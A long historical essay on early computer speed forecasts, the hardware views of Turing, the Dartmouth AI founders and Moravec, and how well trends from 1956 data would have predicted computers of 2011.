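Two computer makers gave figures while competing for contracts from nuclear weapons laboratories. According to *IBM Stretch (7030)*, the laboratory at Livermore in California asked for bids on a fast computer, and UNIVAC won the contract for LARC, the Livermore Atomic Research Computer, by promising delivery in 29 months. IBM had offered a machine four to five times as fast as Livermore requested, but it wanted 42 months to deliver it and $3.5 million instead of $2.5 million.

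In September 1955, most of a year before the Dartmouth meeting, IBM proposed to the Los Alamos laboratory a computer with a "speed at least 100 times greater than that of existing machines". This computer became Stretch. IBM received approval for a $4.3 million contract in November 1956 and planned to deliver the computer in 1960.

Engineers from both companies described their plans at the Eastern Joint Computer Conference in New York in December 1956 (*Proceedings of the Eastern Joint Computer Conference*, 1957). Stephen Dunwell, who ran the Stretch project, estimated that Stretch would be at least 100 times as fast as the fastest general-purpose computer in use and would execute "a million or more instructions a second". Presper Eckert of UNIVAC said that LARC would be over 100 times as fast as existing scientific computers but cost only a little more than twice as much as earlier systems,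 and that the customer could expect it in 1958. His figures imply that price-performance would improve by a factor of nearly 50 in one step.

The planned speeds can be compared with those of the IBM 704:

| | IBM 704 | LARC (planned) | Stretch (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point addition (microseconds) | 84 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Floating-point multiplication (microseconds) | 204 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Main memory cycle (microseconds) | 12 | 4 | 2 |
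| Largest possible memory (words) | 32,768 | 97,500 | 1,000,000 |

LARC's arithmetic was to be only 21 to 26 times as fast as the 704's. Eckert expected much of the remaining gain to come from keeping the whole machine busy. One processor would handle input and output while another calculated, and LARC would fetch the data for one instruction while executing the one before. A customer could also add a second arithmetic computer, which would nearly double the speed on some problems for less than 50 percent more money. Even so, "over 100 times" seems high if Eckert was comparing LARC with a 704, so he may have had a slower machine in mind.

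Dunwell's factor is easier to reproduce. Moving a number between Stretch's memory and its arithmetic unit would add about 0.2 microseconds, so an addition with one such transfer would take 0.8 microseconds, making it 105 times as fast as on the 704. But the main memory was to be only six times as fast as the 704's, so to keep the arithmetic unit supplied with numbers, IBM planned to divide the memory into sections that could work at the same time and to add small memories with a cycle of half a microsecond.

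### How Stretch turned out

Stretch ran at about 1.2 million instructions per second in 1961, so Dunwell was right about "a million or more". His factor of 100 was less accurate. Stretch was 52 times as fast as the 704 if the 704 is rated at 23,000 instructions per second, its speed on scientific programs, and 30 times if the 704 is rated at 40,000. In an undated sales proposal to General Electric, IBM rated the version it recommended at 34 times the 704 and a larger version at 168 times, so the factor also depended on how much equipment the customer bought.

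IBM considered Stretch a disappointment. According to computer-history.info's *The IBM 7030 (STRETCH)*, T. J. Watson, the head of the company, criticised the project for missing its goals and ended sales. Several years later he acknowledged that the technology developed for it had been strategically important to IBM. IBM's more modest transistor computer, the 7090, reached the market before Stretch. It could run programs written for the 709, a tube machine, and was about seven times as fast.

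The original target was still a fairly good forecast. It was too high by a factor of two to three, or between one and two doublings. A reader who believed IBM in 1956 would have predicted the speed of computers in 1961 much more accurately than one who assumed they would become only a few times faster.

### What was to come after Stretch and LARC

Eckert came closer than anyone else at the conference to predicting continuous growth. He called LARC the latest step in "a long-range plan for super computers" and said circuits and memories then under development would raise speeds further "as time goes on". He gave no speeds or dates for later machines.

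Eckert did not think the next machine could repeat LARC's 100-fold gain in speed over its predecessors in the same way. LARC's circuits were to run at 2 million pulses per second, slightly fewer than the 2.25 million of UNIVAC I, the company's computer of 1951, so the gain had to come from doing more during each pulse and doing more things at once. Eckert thought LARC already used such methods about as much as programmers could handle, and that future increases would have to come largely from better components.

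Engineers had several better components to choose from. James Weiner, the chairman of the conference, thought the vacuum tube might soon be used in digital computers only for a few special applications. John Carr, president of the Association for Computing Machinery, said in his closing summary that speakers agreed the tube was finished but disagreed violently about its successor. Some used transistors and resistors alone, while others built their logic circuits from magnetic parts.

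The most exotic candidate was Dudley Buck's cryotron, a switch made of superconducting wire. The wire loses its electrical resistance at a very low temperature, and the magnetic field of a second wire can restore the resistance. Albert Slade and Howard McMahon, who worked on the cryotron with Buck, proposed a memory made of cryotrons that would compare a request with all its contents at once. Carr wrote in the *Proceedings of the Eastern Joint Computer Conference* that it could find one item among half a million in about 10 microseconds. Even if a 704 could have held that many words, it would have needed six seconds just to read them. The proposed gain for this one job was therefore a factor of 600,000, far more than anyone promised for a whole computer.

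Cryotrons did not replace transistors, but a forecaster in 1956 could expect progress without knowing which technology would win. Several rivals were working or close to it, so it was reasonable to expect that at least one would be much faster than tubes. It was harder to predict whether the winner would keep improving for decades, and knowing the candidates was not enough to tell.

Some engineers expected much more than faster machines. Dunwell assumed, much too optimistically, that machines would be able to interpret speech and handwriting within Stretch's working life. Carr looked forward to a computer that could learn from its surroundings and handle situations its designers had not planned for. He called this the field's "ultimate challenge" and thought it might be unattainable. He saw parallel computers, larger memories and solid-state circuits as only steps towards it.

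### The sceptics

People often tell stories of experts who thought a handful of computers would be enough for the world. Everett Calhoun of the Stanford Research Institute, who had just spent four months visiting computer developers in 20 countries, told one at the conference. Asked why Europe lagged behind in magnetic tape equipment, he recalled an article from about five years earlier in a London technical journal. According to the article, one large American-style computer could do all the computing England needed, so there was no point in making any. Calhoun added that "now they are all embarrassed."

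This account is second-hand, and Calhoun named neither the journal nor the writer. Even if he remembered it correctly, the article is poor evidence that people expected computers to stay slow. A writer who thinks one machine can do a whole country's calculations must consider it very fast. The writer's mistake was to assume that the amount of work would stay the same, which von Neumann had warned against in 1949.

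In the opening address, Howard Engstrom of the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking and electronic intelligence service, told the engineers that their overoptimism was "a definite fact" and that too many vital machines arrived late. He would rather have a computer that ran at half the feasible speed but arrived on time. He still expected the industry, which was already selling more than $1 billion of equipment a year, to grow at least tenfold before the market became saturated.

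Eckert also doubted that most customers could use all of LARC's speed in the next few years. Dunwell worried that nobody could write instructions by hand for a machine that executed a million of them a second, and planned to have the computer assemble most of its own programs from a simpler mathematical description.

All these objections were about delivery dates, programming and demand, and none of the speakers argued that computers were close to a physical limit. Someone who took Engstrom's advice literally and halved IBM's promise for Stretch would have expected a machine 50 times as fast as the 704, which is almost exactly what scientific users got.

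### Shrinking components, 1958 to 1963

Within a few years of the conference, engineers and journalists made bolder predictions about component size. In the autumn of 1958 the US Army's Diamond Ordnance Fuze Laboratories held a two-day meeting on the subject and published the papers as *Symposium on Microminiaturization of Electronic Assemblies* (1958). According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart discussed how integrated circuits would shrink in 1959 or 1960, at least five years before Moore's projection.

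By February 1960 the idea had reached hobbyists. In *Microelectronics*, an editorial for the magazine *Radio-Electronics*, Hugo Gernsback (1960) reported that laboratories had made transistors and other parts too small to see with the naked eye. He expected hearing aids with such parts to be on sale by the mid-1960s, and radios much less than an inch square by 1965 or earlier. He thought that hundreds of radios, without their batteries and speakers, would eventually fit in a thimble.

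Gernsback gave three reasons why the industry would keep shrinking its products. Smaller parts need less material and so cost less. Making them together eliminates soldered joints, which often failed. And the armed forces and the space programme could not tolerate large or unreliable equipment. These reasons apply to every further reduction in size, so they support expecting continued progress. Gernsback also wrote that the shrinking had recently accelerated "at an unprecedented rate", but he gave no figure.

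Parts of the editorial were unsound. Gernsback wrote that laboratories could already produce components made of films a single molecule thick, but the insulating layer in commercial transistors did not become nearly that thin until the mid-2000s. He also expected atomic batteries to power these tiny devices within ten years.

Gernsback listed his earlier articles on shrinking electronics, which began with "Midget Radio Sets" in January 1931 and included "Minitelevision" in August 1956, the summer of the Dartmouth meeting. So before anyone had built an integrated circuit, magazine readers were already familiar with the expectation that electronic parts would keep getting smaller. This was much vaguer than a predicted growth rate, and it concerned radios and televisions more than computers.

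*Microelectronics Circa 1963*, published in Electronics World in 1963, was more quantitative. In it, William Hamlin of Fairchild Semiconductor charted how many parts fit into a cubic foot, from the equipment of the Second World War to the human brain. Integrated circuits already allowed more than a million. The limit shown for ordinary semiconductor devices was 10 trillion, about 20 times the roughly 500 billion in the brain. So two years before Moore's article, an engineer at the company where Moore worked was telling the public that circuits could become millions of times denser.

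The limit turned out to be too low. The Core i7-3960X has 2.27 billion transistors on 435 square millimetres. If each chip is one millimetre thick, about 65,000 of them fit into a cubic foot and contain roughly 150 trillion transistors in total. That is 15 times the chart's limit and 300 times its figure for the brain. At 130 watts each, the chips would give off more than 8 megawatts of heat, so nobody could run them packed this tightly.

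Hamlin's own near-term prediction was modest. He thought it "not too farfetched" to imagine that within about five years integrated circuits would be in all types of industrial and consumer equipment, probably including small business computers.

### Whether anyone stated a rate by 1956

By the end of 1956, von Neumann had predicted faster machines, and Dunwell and Eckert had each promised a 100-fold increase in speed. None of them stated a sustained rate of growth.

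The goal for Stretch described a single planned improvement, although a growth rate can be calculated from it. If Stretch had reached 100 times the speed of the 704 in 1960, six years after IBM introduced the 704, speed would have doubled every 11 months. Dunwell did not suggest that the machine after Stretch would continue at that rate, and Eckert explained why the machine after LARC would have to get its speed from a different source.

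These papers state no rate, which is not very surprising, because engineers describing a particular machine have little reason to discuss the next 50 years. A rate is more likely to appear in works about the future of computing in general. Forrester, Boyd and colleagues (1948), in *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers*, considered what the armed forces could do with computers. RAND's *The Digital Computer* (1954), a talk to radio engineers in Los Angeles, dealt with expected advances in hardware. Companies also had internal plans, such as the one Eckert mentioned, and these may well have included target speeds for several generations of machines.

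The claim that nobody had stated a rate of growth by 1956 is much safer for well-known forecasts than for everything that engineers wrote, because a single sentence in any such document could disprove it. The later history of the idea gives the claim some support, since the earliest forerunner of Moore that Wikipedia mentions is Engelbart, whose work on scaling came three or four years after the Dartmouth meeting.

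## What the founders of AI thought about computer capacity

Large neural networks needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1956, but the people who planned AI research then may not have thought their work required so much. If they believed existing computers were nearly good enough, their optimism did not depend on foreseeing faster ones.

The founders of AI could easily have found out what engineers were planning. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, worked at IBM. In September 1955, within a month of the Dartmouth proposal of 31 August, IBM proposed the Stretch computer to Los Alamos.

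### Turing's billion digits

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play this game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

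Turing measured storage in binary digits, so the 10⁹ he predicted is 125 megabytes. The computer he used at Manchester stored about 165,000 bits, so he was counting on about 6,000 times as much memory within half a century. That is a doubling about every four years, though he did not express it as a rate. He thought existing techniques could already provide 10⁷ bits, which left a factor of only 100 for the next half-century. He also knew how quickly memory had been growing, since even a thousand digits had been very rare until fairly recently.

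Turing was right about memory. In 1956 IBM was planning a memory of up to a million words for its Stretch computer. A million words would be at least 36 million bits. By 2000 an ordinary personal computer had roughly the 10⁹ bits Turing wanted.

Turing based this figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end, and thought most of the capacity probably stored visual impressions and only a very small fraction served the higher types of thinking. He would have been surprised if the imitation game required more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. In a 1947 lecture, according to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, he compared the planned memory of the ACE, a computer he had designed, with that of a minnow.

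Turing thought computers were already fast enough. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells do, which he regarded as a "margin of safety". This is the weakest step in his reasoning, because billions of nerve cells work at the same time, while a computer of the 1950s executed one instruction after another. A thousandfold advantage for each part was far too small to make up for that. The IBM 704 read 36 bits every 12 microseconds. With 10⁹ bits of storage, it would have taken five and a half minutes to read its memory once, longer than the five minutes the interrogator had. A program would not have to read all of its memory for every answer, but it would have to choose very well which parts to read.

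Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so 60 people working at his speed for fifty years could produce the necessary 10⁹. He wanted a quicker method and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind, then teaching it. Machine learning eventually took a similar route, but most of the computing power needed to build such a system goes into the teaching, for which Turing made no separate allowance. Training GPT-3, which produces fluent conversation, would have taken an IBM 704 more than a trillion years.

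Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his forecast. His friend Robin Gandy said that Turing meant the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda", a remark Jack Copeland quotes in an introduction to it. Turing may therefore have been less confident about the date than he sounded. His reliance on better hardware is harder to dismiss as propaganda, because it was part of his question. He asked whether a computer with enough storage and suitably increased speed could play the game, and he expressly set aside whether any existing computer could.

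### The proposal of 1955

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) deals with computer capacity in one sentence. It says that the speed and memory of computers of the time "may be insufficient" to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle is "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

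The founders of AI claimed that, for the time being, better programs would help more than better machines. They did not claim that an IBM 704 could match a brain, and their view was compatible with expecting to need faster computers later. They promised only a significant advance on one or more problems in a summer, which existing machines might well have allowed.

The founders' budget of $13,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop covered salaries, travel, rent and a secretary, but no computer time. This is only weak evidence that they expected to need little computer time, because participants from IBM and Bell Laboratories could presumably use their employers' machines.

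The organisers also described their own research plans, and none of them asked for a faster computer. Shannon wanted to study how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. McCarthy wanted an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself. Minsky warned that a machine learning by trial and error would progress only in "painfully slow steps", but his remedy was to have it form abstractions.

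Rochester had the most experience with hardware. His group had simulated networks of neurons on a computer without finding a way to solve problems that required originality. He attributed this to "too many unknown links" between the activity of neurons and problem solving, which was a lack of knowledge rather than a slow computer. He thought researchers would probably succeed eventually, either by copying the brain or by programming a computer directly, but could not tell "how many years or generations it would take". Computers would have had time to improve over generations, although he did not make that argument.

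### Why they worried about search

The founders worried about how much calculation problems would take. McCarthy and colleagues pointed out that a machine that can check answers to a problem can solve it by trying every possible answer in order. They considered this inefficient and wanted a theory of how much calculation a problem requires.

Ray Solomonoff, who stayed at Dartmouth for the whole summer, circulated *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff, 1956), which described a machine that would learn arithmetic from worked examples, each written on a grid of 70 squares. With nine possible symbols for each square, there are 9⁷⁰ possible grids, or about 6 × 10⁶⁶. Even if a Core i7-3960X could examine one grid per instruction, it would need about 10⁴⁸ years to examine them all. Solomonoff's machine would instead look for small patterns that had correctly predicted missing symbols and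 combine the useful ones into larger patterns.

He wrote that this "meager apparatus", meaning a few general rules rather than a small computer, allowed work to start immediately. He mentioned hardware in an appendix, where he wrote that he expected the computer's memory or speed to determine how finely the machine could distinguish between patterns of very low value.

Ray Solomonoff's notes on the Dartmouth meeting are the main source for Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. On 23 July the psychiatrist Ross Ashby spoke about the homeostat, a machine that changed its own connections until it became stable. The time this took rose exponentially with the number of units. Ray Solomonoff recorded McCarthy's view that the only real problem was search and "how to speed it up".

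Faster computers do little to offset exponential growth in a search. If each unit added to the size of a problem doubles the search time, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more units in the same time. A method that avoids most of the search helps far more. Minsky (1961) took the same position in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He estimated that a complete exploration of chess would involve about 10¹²⁰ move choices, and concluded that better hardware alone could not solve all the field's problems. He hoped to reduce the search through pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction.

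This reasoning was sound for chess and mathematical proofs, but it does not apply to every task. Recognising a photograph with AlexNet takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, which would take a 704 two and a half days and a Core i7-3960X about a sixtieth of a second. The founders concentrated on problems in which the possibilities multiply at every step, so they had little occasion to notice problems in which speed alone determines whether a program is useful.

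At Dartmouth on 7 August, McCarthy asked the group about a joint chess project, possibly on an IBM 704. Julian Bigelow, the engineer who had built von Neumann's computer at Princeton, was "not so optimistic" about how good thinking machines could be in a few years. Solomonoff's notes don't record the reasons for Bigelow's doubts, which may have had nothing to do with hardware.

### The objection from the size of the brain

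The 2013 commenter on *AI prediction case study 1* thought the founders should have taken the size of the brain as a warning. The commenter relied on Moravec's estimate that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1997) estimated that a computer would need about 1,000 MIPS to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. He multiplied this by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina. By his estimate, the 704, which actually ran at 23,000 to 40,000 instructions per second, was between 2.5 and 4.3 billion times too slow. The commenter's figure of 25 billion was too high, but correcting it hardly weakens the objection.

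Turing had published estimates of the brain's memory in 1950, so the founders did not need Moravec's estimate, which came four decades after Dartmouth. The largest core memory of a 704 held 1.2 million bits. By Turing's range, the brain held between 8,500 times and 850 million times as much. If a story in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP* is accurate, the prominent engineer Vannevar Bush also considered how much hardware a brain would require, and predicted that an electronic one would be the size of the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it.

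A better reply is that the brain might be very inefficient, as it plainly is at arithmetic. By Nordhaus's figures, a person takes 80 seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers, and an IBM 704 did more than 4,000 multiplications per second. The machine was therefore over 300,000 times as fast as the brain, even though the brain has vastly more memory. The Foresight Institute writes that early researchers must have found it inconceivable that a computer could solve differential equations with ease but lack the power to play with children's blocks.

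The first AI programs seemed to support this. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that only two groups came to Dartmouth with results from working programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel had one that learned to play draughts. Samuel's program eventually played better than he did, though the world champion beat it in all four of their correspondence games in 1965.

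Both programs worked on problems with a few exact rules, much like arithmetic. They were good evidence that a small machine could do some things people consider intelligent, but poor evidence about seeing or understanding English, for which nobody could write down the rules. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of intelligence resembles arithmetic rather than sight, and in 1956 nobody had tried enough tasks to know.

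The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, took the gap between brains and computers seriously but was still very optimistic about how soon money and progress would close it. In 1962 he wrote that a small lizard is handicapped by its small brain. He thought that once people could build a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence, they could build one with a baby's "at many times the expense". He guessed that this would happen by 1978 and cost between $50 million and $5 billion (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). The geometric mean of that range, $500 million, would have bought 250 IBM 704s.

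### Moravec's argument of 1976

Moravec came to the opposite view of hardware from the founders as a student of McCarthy's at Stanford. In the early 1970s he worked on stereoscopic vision, which recovers depth by comparing two images. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he soon saw that the laboratory's PDP-10 computer was "hugely insufficient" to do even this in real time. The whole nervous system does far more, so he concluded that human-level intelligence would need enormously more speed and memory.

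In May 1976 Hans Moravec wrote up the argument as *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He compared the processing power of computers and nervous systems, using low-level vision as one yardstick, and considered how to connect many processors to work together. If he was right, AI researchers had struggled for twenty years partly because their machines were much too weak to reproduce human abilities.

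McCarthy replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. He also thought that computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. After twenty years of faster machines, he held a stronger form of the position in the 1955 proposal. According to Moravec, McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

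McCarthy's figures imply that in 1976 Moravec was asking for a millionfold increase in computing power. If "present" power meant about 1 MIPS, he was asking for a million MIPS, a hundredth of the estimate he published in 1997. Even the person who had thought hardest about the question changed his answer by a factor of about 100 in two decades, which is a good reason not to expect a reliable figure from the Dartmouth organisers.

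Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT*, argued that AI had progressed slowly because its researchers had not benefited from faster computers for decades. Their number rose while funding fell, so each had to use a cheaper machine, and the power available to a typical program stayed at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 that power doubled every year, reaching several hundred MIPS by 1998. Chess was the main visible exception, because its prestige attracted large computer companies.

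The Foresight Institute argues that the shortage also pushed researchers towards algorithms that ran quickly on single-processor computers. If so, the lack of hardware also held back programming. A researcher with a 1-MIPS computer could hardly discover that a method worked if it needed a million times as much power.

Chess allows a rough test of who was right. In 1957, as Muehlhauser notes, Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. A modern program could apparently have matched Kasparov on an ordinary personal computer of 1994. If that computer was as fast as a Pentium of the same year, it was about 19 times as fast as the CDC 6600, the supercomputer available in 1967. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, the CDC 6600 would have been about 300 points weaker than Kasparov, even with the best program written since. Simon's prediction therefore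 failed because both the hardware and the programs were inadequate, but in chess McCarthy was largely right that programmers were far from using the full potential of their machines.

For language and vision, the evidence favours Moravec, since the programs that succeeded needed far more power than any machine of 1976 had. This does not strictly refute McCarthy, because nobody has proved that a much smaller program is impossible. McCarthy's billionfold remark was also reasonable, because faster processors would not have been enough without back-propagation and the other methods that researchers developed for training large networks.

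### Steady effort and insight

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues judged the Dartmouth proposal "surprisingly good". The organisers had built computers and programming tools, so they knew from experience what machines could do. They divided the problem sensibly and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. In 1955 there was no solid reason to call their goals unfeasible, and their only failing was too little humility about which parts might be hard.

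The assessment gives the organisers too little credit for their remarks on hardware. It infers that they must have thought most of the brain's processing was wasted, but omits their concession that the computers of the time might be too small. Given that concession, they needed to assume such waste only for what they hoped to achieve on those machines.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished between "grind", hard work that will reliably reach a goal if people put in enough of it, and "insight", which requires new and unexpected ideas. They regarded Moore's law as perhaps the ultimate example of grind, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a fairly predictable rate of growth. Forecasters who derive a date for AI from Moore's law usually assume that grind is enough. The Dartmouth organisers assumed nearly the opposite, since they expected progress to come from a few people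 having good ideas together.

Parts of the 2014 assessment are out of date, including Armstrong and colleagues' statement that the Dartmouth tasks "haven't been successfully completed even today". The organisers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. Language models now do the first three. Self-improvement is under way but incomplete. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The organisers therefore had feasible goals but misjudged the time and effort required.

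The founders were also wrong about the method, since nobody has written the precise description of language their conjecture required. Developers instead trained networks on enormous amounts of text, which took far more computing power than following written rules would have.

To illustrate insight, Armstrong and colleagues asked how anyone could predict when someone would solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

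Their point about timing still holds, because it is hard to think of a trend from which anyone in 2014 could have predicted that date. But the line between steady effort and insight is less clear than it was. Developers spent years building faster chips, buying more of them and training larger models, and one of those models then helped to find a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years.

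## What an extrapolation from the data of 1956 would have shown

Several engineers of the 1950s expected much faster computers, but none of their well-known forecasts gave a rate of growth. The fourth premise of the 2013 claim is the stronger statement that nothing known in 1956 supported expecting such growth. The most direct test of this premise is to make the forecast using only figures published by then.

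### The figures in print

The US Navy published the first lists of computers. According to the Office of Naval Research's *A Survey of Automatic Digital Computers* (1953), A. E. Smith of that office published a survey of large computers in 1947 and 1948 and updated it in 1950. N. M. Blachman began a new one early in 1953, when many machines that had only been designs in 1950 were already running.

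Martin Weik's *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*, prepared for the US Army, followed in December 1955. It gave addition and multiplication times for most of its 84 systems, and the Department of Commerce sold copies for $4.75. In the foreword, Weik told readers to use the comparison tables "with utmost caution" and said each description probably contained at least one error.

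Weik had good reason for the warning. The Digital Computer Newsletter (January 1955) describes a machine whose specifications match those of NORC, the Navy's fast calculator. An addition took 15 microseconds, but the machine completed only a little over 14,000 operations per second, or one every 70 microseconds. Most of that time went on fetching numbers, storing results and checking them. A forecaster who mixed addition times with complete operation times could have been wrong by a factor of almost five before extrapolating.

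These numbers were available in 1956, but a forecaster would have had to graph them. Kenneth Knight's long series on computer performance did not appear in the magazine *Datamation* until 1966. Together with a second paper, it covered machines from 1944 to 1967, according to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016).

### Projecting addition times to 2011

Five well-known machines from Weik's survey span the first decade of electronic computing. IAS is the computer that von Neumann's group built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The 704 is dated to 1955 because Weik found only one in existence at the end of that year. All the times exclude memory access.

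| Machine | Year | Addition (microseconds) | Additions per second | Multiplication (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1946 | 200 | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| UNIVAC I | 1951 | 120 | 8,300 | 1,800 |
| IAS | 1952 | 31 | 32,000 | 620 |
| NORC | 1954 | 15 | 67,000 | 31 |
| IBM 704 | 1955 | 12 | 83,000 | 228 |

A least-squares line through the logarithms of the addition speeds rises by 33 percent a year, so speed doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, a computer in 2011 would have added numbers about 104 million times as fast as the 704.

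Instruction rates grew by a factor of between 4.4 million and 7.7 million from the 704 to the Core i7-3960X. Compared with a round figure of 6 million, the projection is 17 times too high, with 26.6 doublings instead of about 22.5. The error is larger for additions alone. The Core i7 can do at most 158 billion additions per second, and the projected figure is 8.7 trillion, 55 times as many.

For a forecast over 56 years from five data points, that is remarkably good. But the result depends heavily on which machines the forecaster uses:

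| Machines used | Doubling time (years) | Projected growth, 1955–2011 | Compared with actual growth of 6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2.1 | 104 million | 17 times too high |
| ENIAC and IBM 704 | 2.2 | 40 million | 7 times too high |
| IAS and IBM 704 | 2.2 | 49 million | 8 times too high |
| All except ENIAC | 1.3 | 9 trillion | 1.5 million times too high |
| UNIVAC I and IBM 704 | 1.2 | 100 trillion | 17 million times too high |
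| NORC and IBM 704 | 3.1 | 270,000 | 22 times too low |
| ENIAC and UNIVAC I | 6.8 | 305 | 20,000 times too low |

Most of the difficulty in extrapolating from the data of 1956 comes from UNIVAC I. It was slow for its date partly because it processed the digits of a number one after another, while ENIAC, IAS and the 704 processed them in parallel. A forecaster who started from UNIVAC I would have mistaken the speedup from parallel arithmetic for part of a lasting trend, although designers could make that switch only once.

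EDVAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the Army after ENIAC, could instead have made a forecaster too pessimistic. *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* lists an average addition time of 864 microseconds for EDVAC, including memory access, and 200 for ENIAC without it. On speed alone, computers seemed to be getting worse. But EDVAC's designers had made progress on size and power. It used 3,563 tubes, compared with ENIAC's 17,468, and drew 50 kilowatts instead of 174.

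Extrapolating from multiplication times gives different results again. A line through all five machines implies a doubling every 1.7 years and growth by a factor of 5 billion, about 900 times too high. With only ENIAC and the 704, the factor is 6.0 million, which is almost exactly right. Replacing the 704 with NORC, which had unusually fast multiplication circuits, raises it to 49 trillion.

A forecaster might also have assumed that speed grew by the same amount every year, not by the same percentage. From ENIAC to the 704, speed rose by about 8,700 additions per second each year. If that had continued, the computers of 2011 would have been only seven times as fast as the 704.

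The data available in 1956 already somewhat favored exponential growth over linear growth. A straight line from ENIAC to the 704 predicts 48,500 additions per second for 1951 and 57,200 for 1952, while an exponential curve between the same two machines predicts 23,900 and 32,600. The actual speeds were 8,300 for UNIVAC I in 1951 and 32,000 for IAS in 1952, so the exponential curve is closer for UNIVAC I and within 2% for IAS. Five machines are too few to settle the question, but someone who tried both curves would have had a reason to prefer the exponential one.

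### A check with Nordhaus's medians

Nordhaus calculated a median computer for each decade, which provides a check that does not depend on five selected machines. He relied largely on the Army's surveys for the 1940s and 1950s, so someone in 1956 could have gathered much of the same data.

His growth rates put just under 48 years between the median machine of the 1950s and that of 2000 to 2006. The table continues the growth from the 1940s to the 1950s for that long:

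| Median | 1940s | 1950s | Growth (logarithmic, % a year) | Projected for 2000–2006 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (manual calculation = 1) | 1,670 | 118,000 | 47.2 | 7.4 × 10¹⁴ | 8.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Cost per million units of power (2006 dollars) | 25.70 | 0.764 | −38.9 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Clock rate (cycles per second) | 25,000 | 180,000 | 21.8 | 6.0 billion | 1.8 billion |
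| Fast memory (bits) | 3,710 | 37,300 | 25.6 | 7.7 billion | 16.4 billion |

(The 1950s cost is the corrected figure, not the misprinted $76.40.)

The projected computing power is about 900 times too high, and the projected cost is 47 times too high. Both errors probably arose because the median computer shrank from a machine that filled a room in the 1950s to a small, cheap one in the 2000s. A forecaster who continued the trend in power would have assumed that people would keep buying large machines. Some did, and their machines far exceeded the projection. Nordhaus rates the supercomputer Blue Gene/L at 1.3 × 10¹⁷ units, 180 times the projected figure.

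The forecasts for clock rate and memory are much better. The clock rate forecast is too high by a factor of 3.3 and the memory forecast too low by a factor of 2.1, after almost half a century in which actual clock rates rose 10,000-fold and actual memory 440,000-fold. An engineer in 1956 could also have looked up both quantities without any formula for computing power.

Forecasts based on older data would have been far too low. Between the late nineteenth century and the period from 1900 to 1939, computing power grew by only 2.4 percent a year. At that rate, it would have roughly tripled between the 1950s and 2011, which is too low by a factor of 2.3 million. Growth from the pre-war machines to those of the 1940s averaged 19 percent a year, and extrapolating that rate gives a figure about 800 times too low.

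The actual rate from the 1950s to the 2000s was 33.0 percent a year. That is the same as the rate from the five addition times, and almost exactly halfway between 19 and 47.2 percent. The close agreement is luck, especially since Nordhaus's index also reflects larger memories and longer words. But the actual rate was well inside the range that the data of 1956 suggested.

### How wrong a 55-year forecast can be

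A forecaster should also know how far to trust the projection. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) works out how the errors of such forecasts grow with time and tests the result on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer.

The model treats progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after an unusually good year the technology continues from its new position rather than returning to its old trend line. The same model works for the logarithm of speed, except that speed drifts up where cost drifts down.

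The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* yearly changes and assumes that it will continue for τ years. Two things can go wrong:

- **New shocks accumulate.** If each yearly shock has a variance of *K*², then τ independent shocks have a combined variance of *K*²τ.
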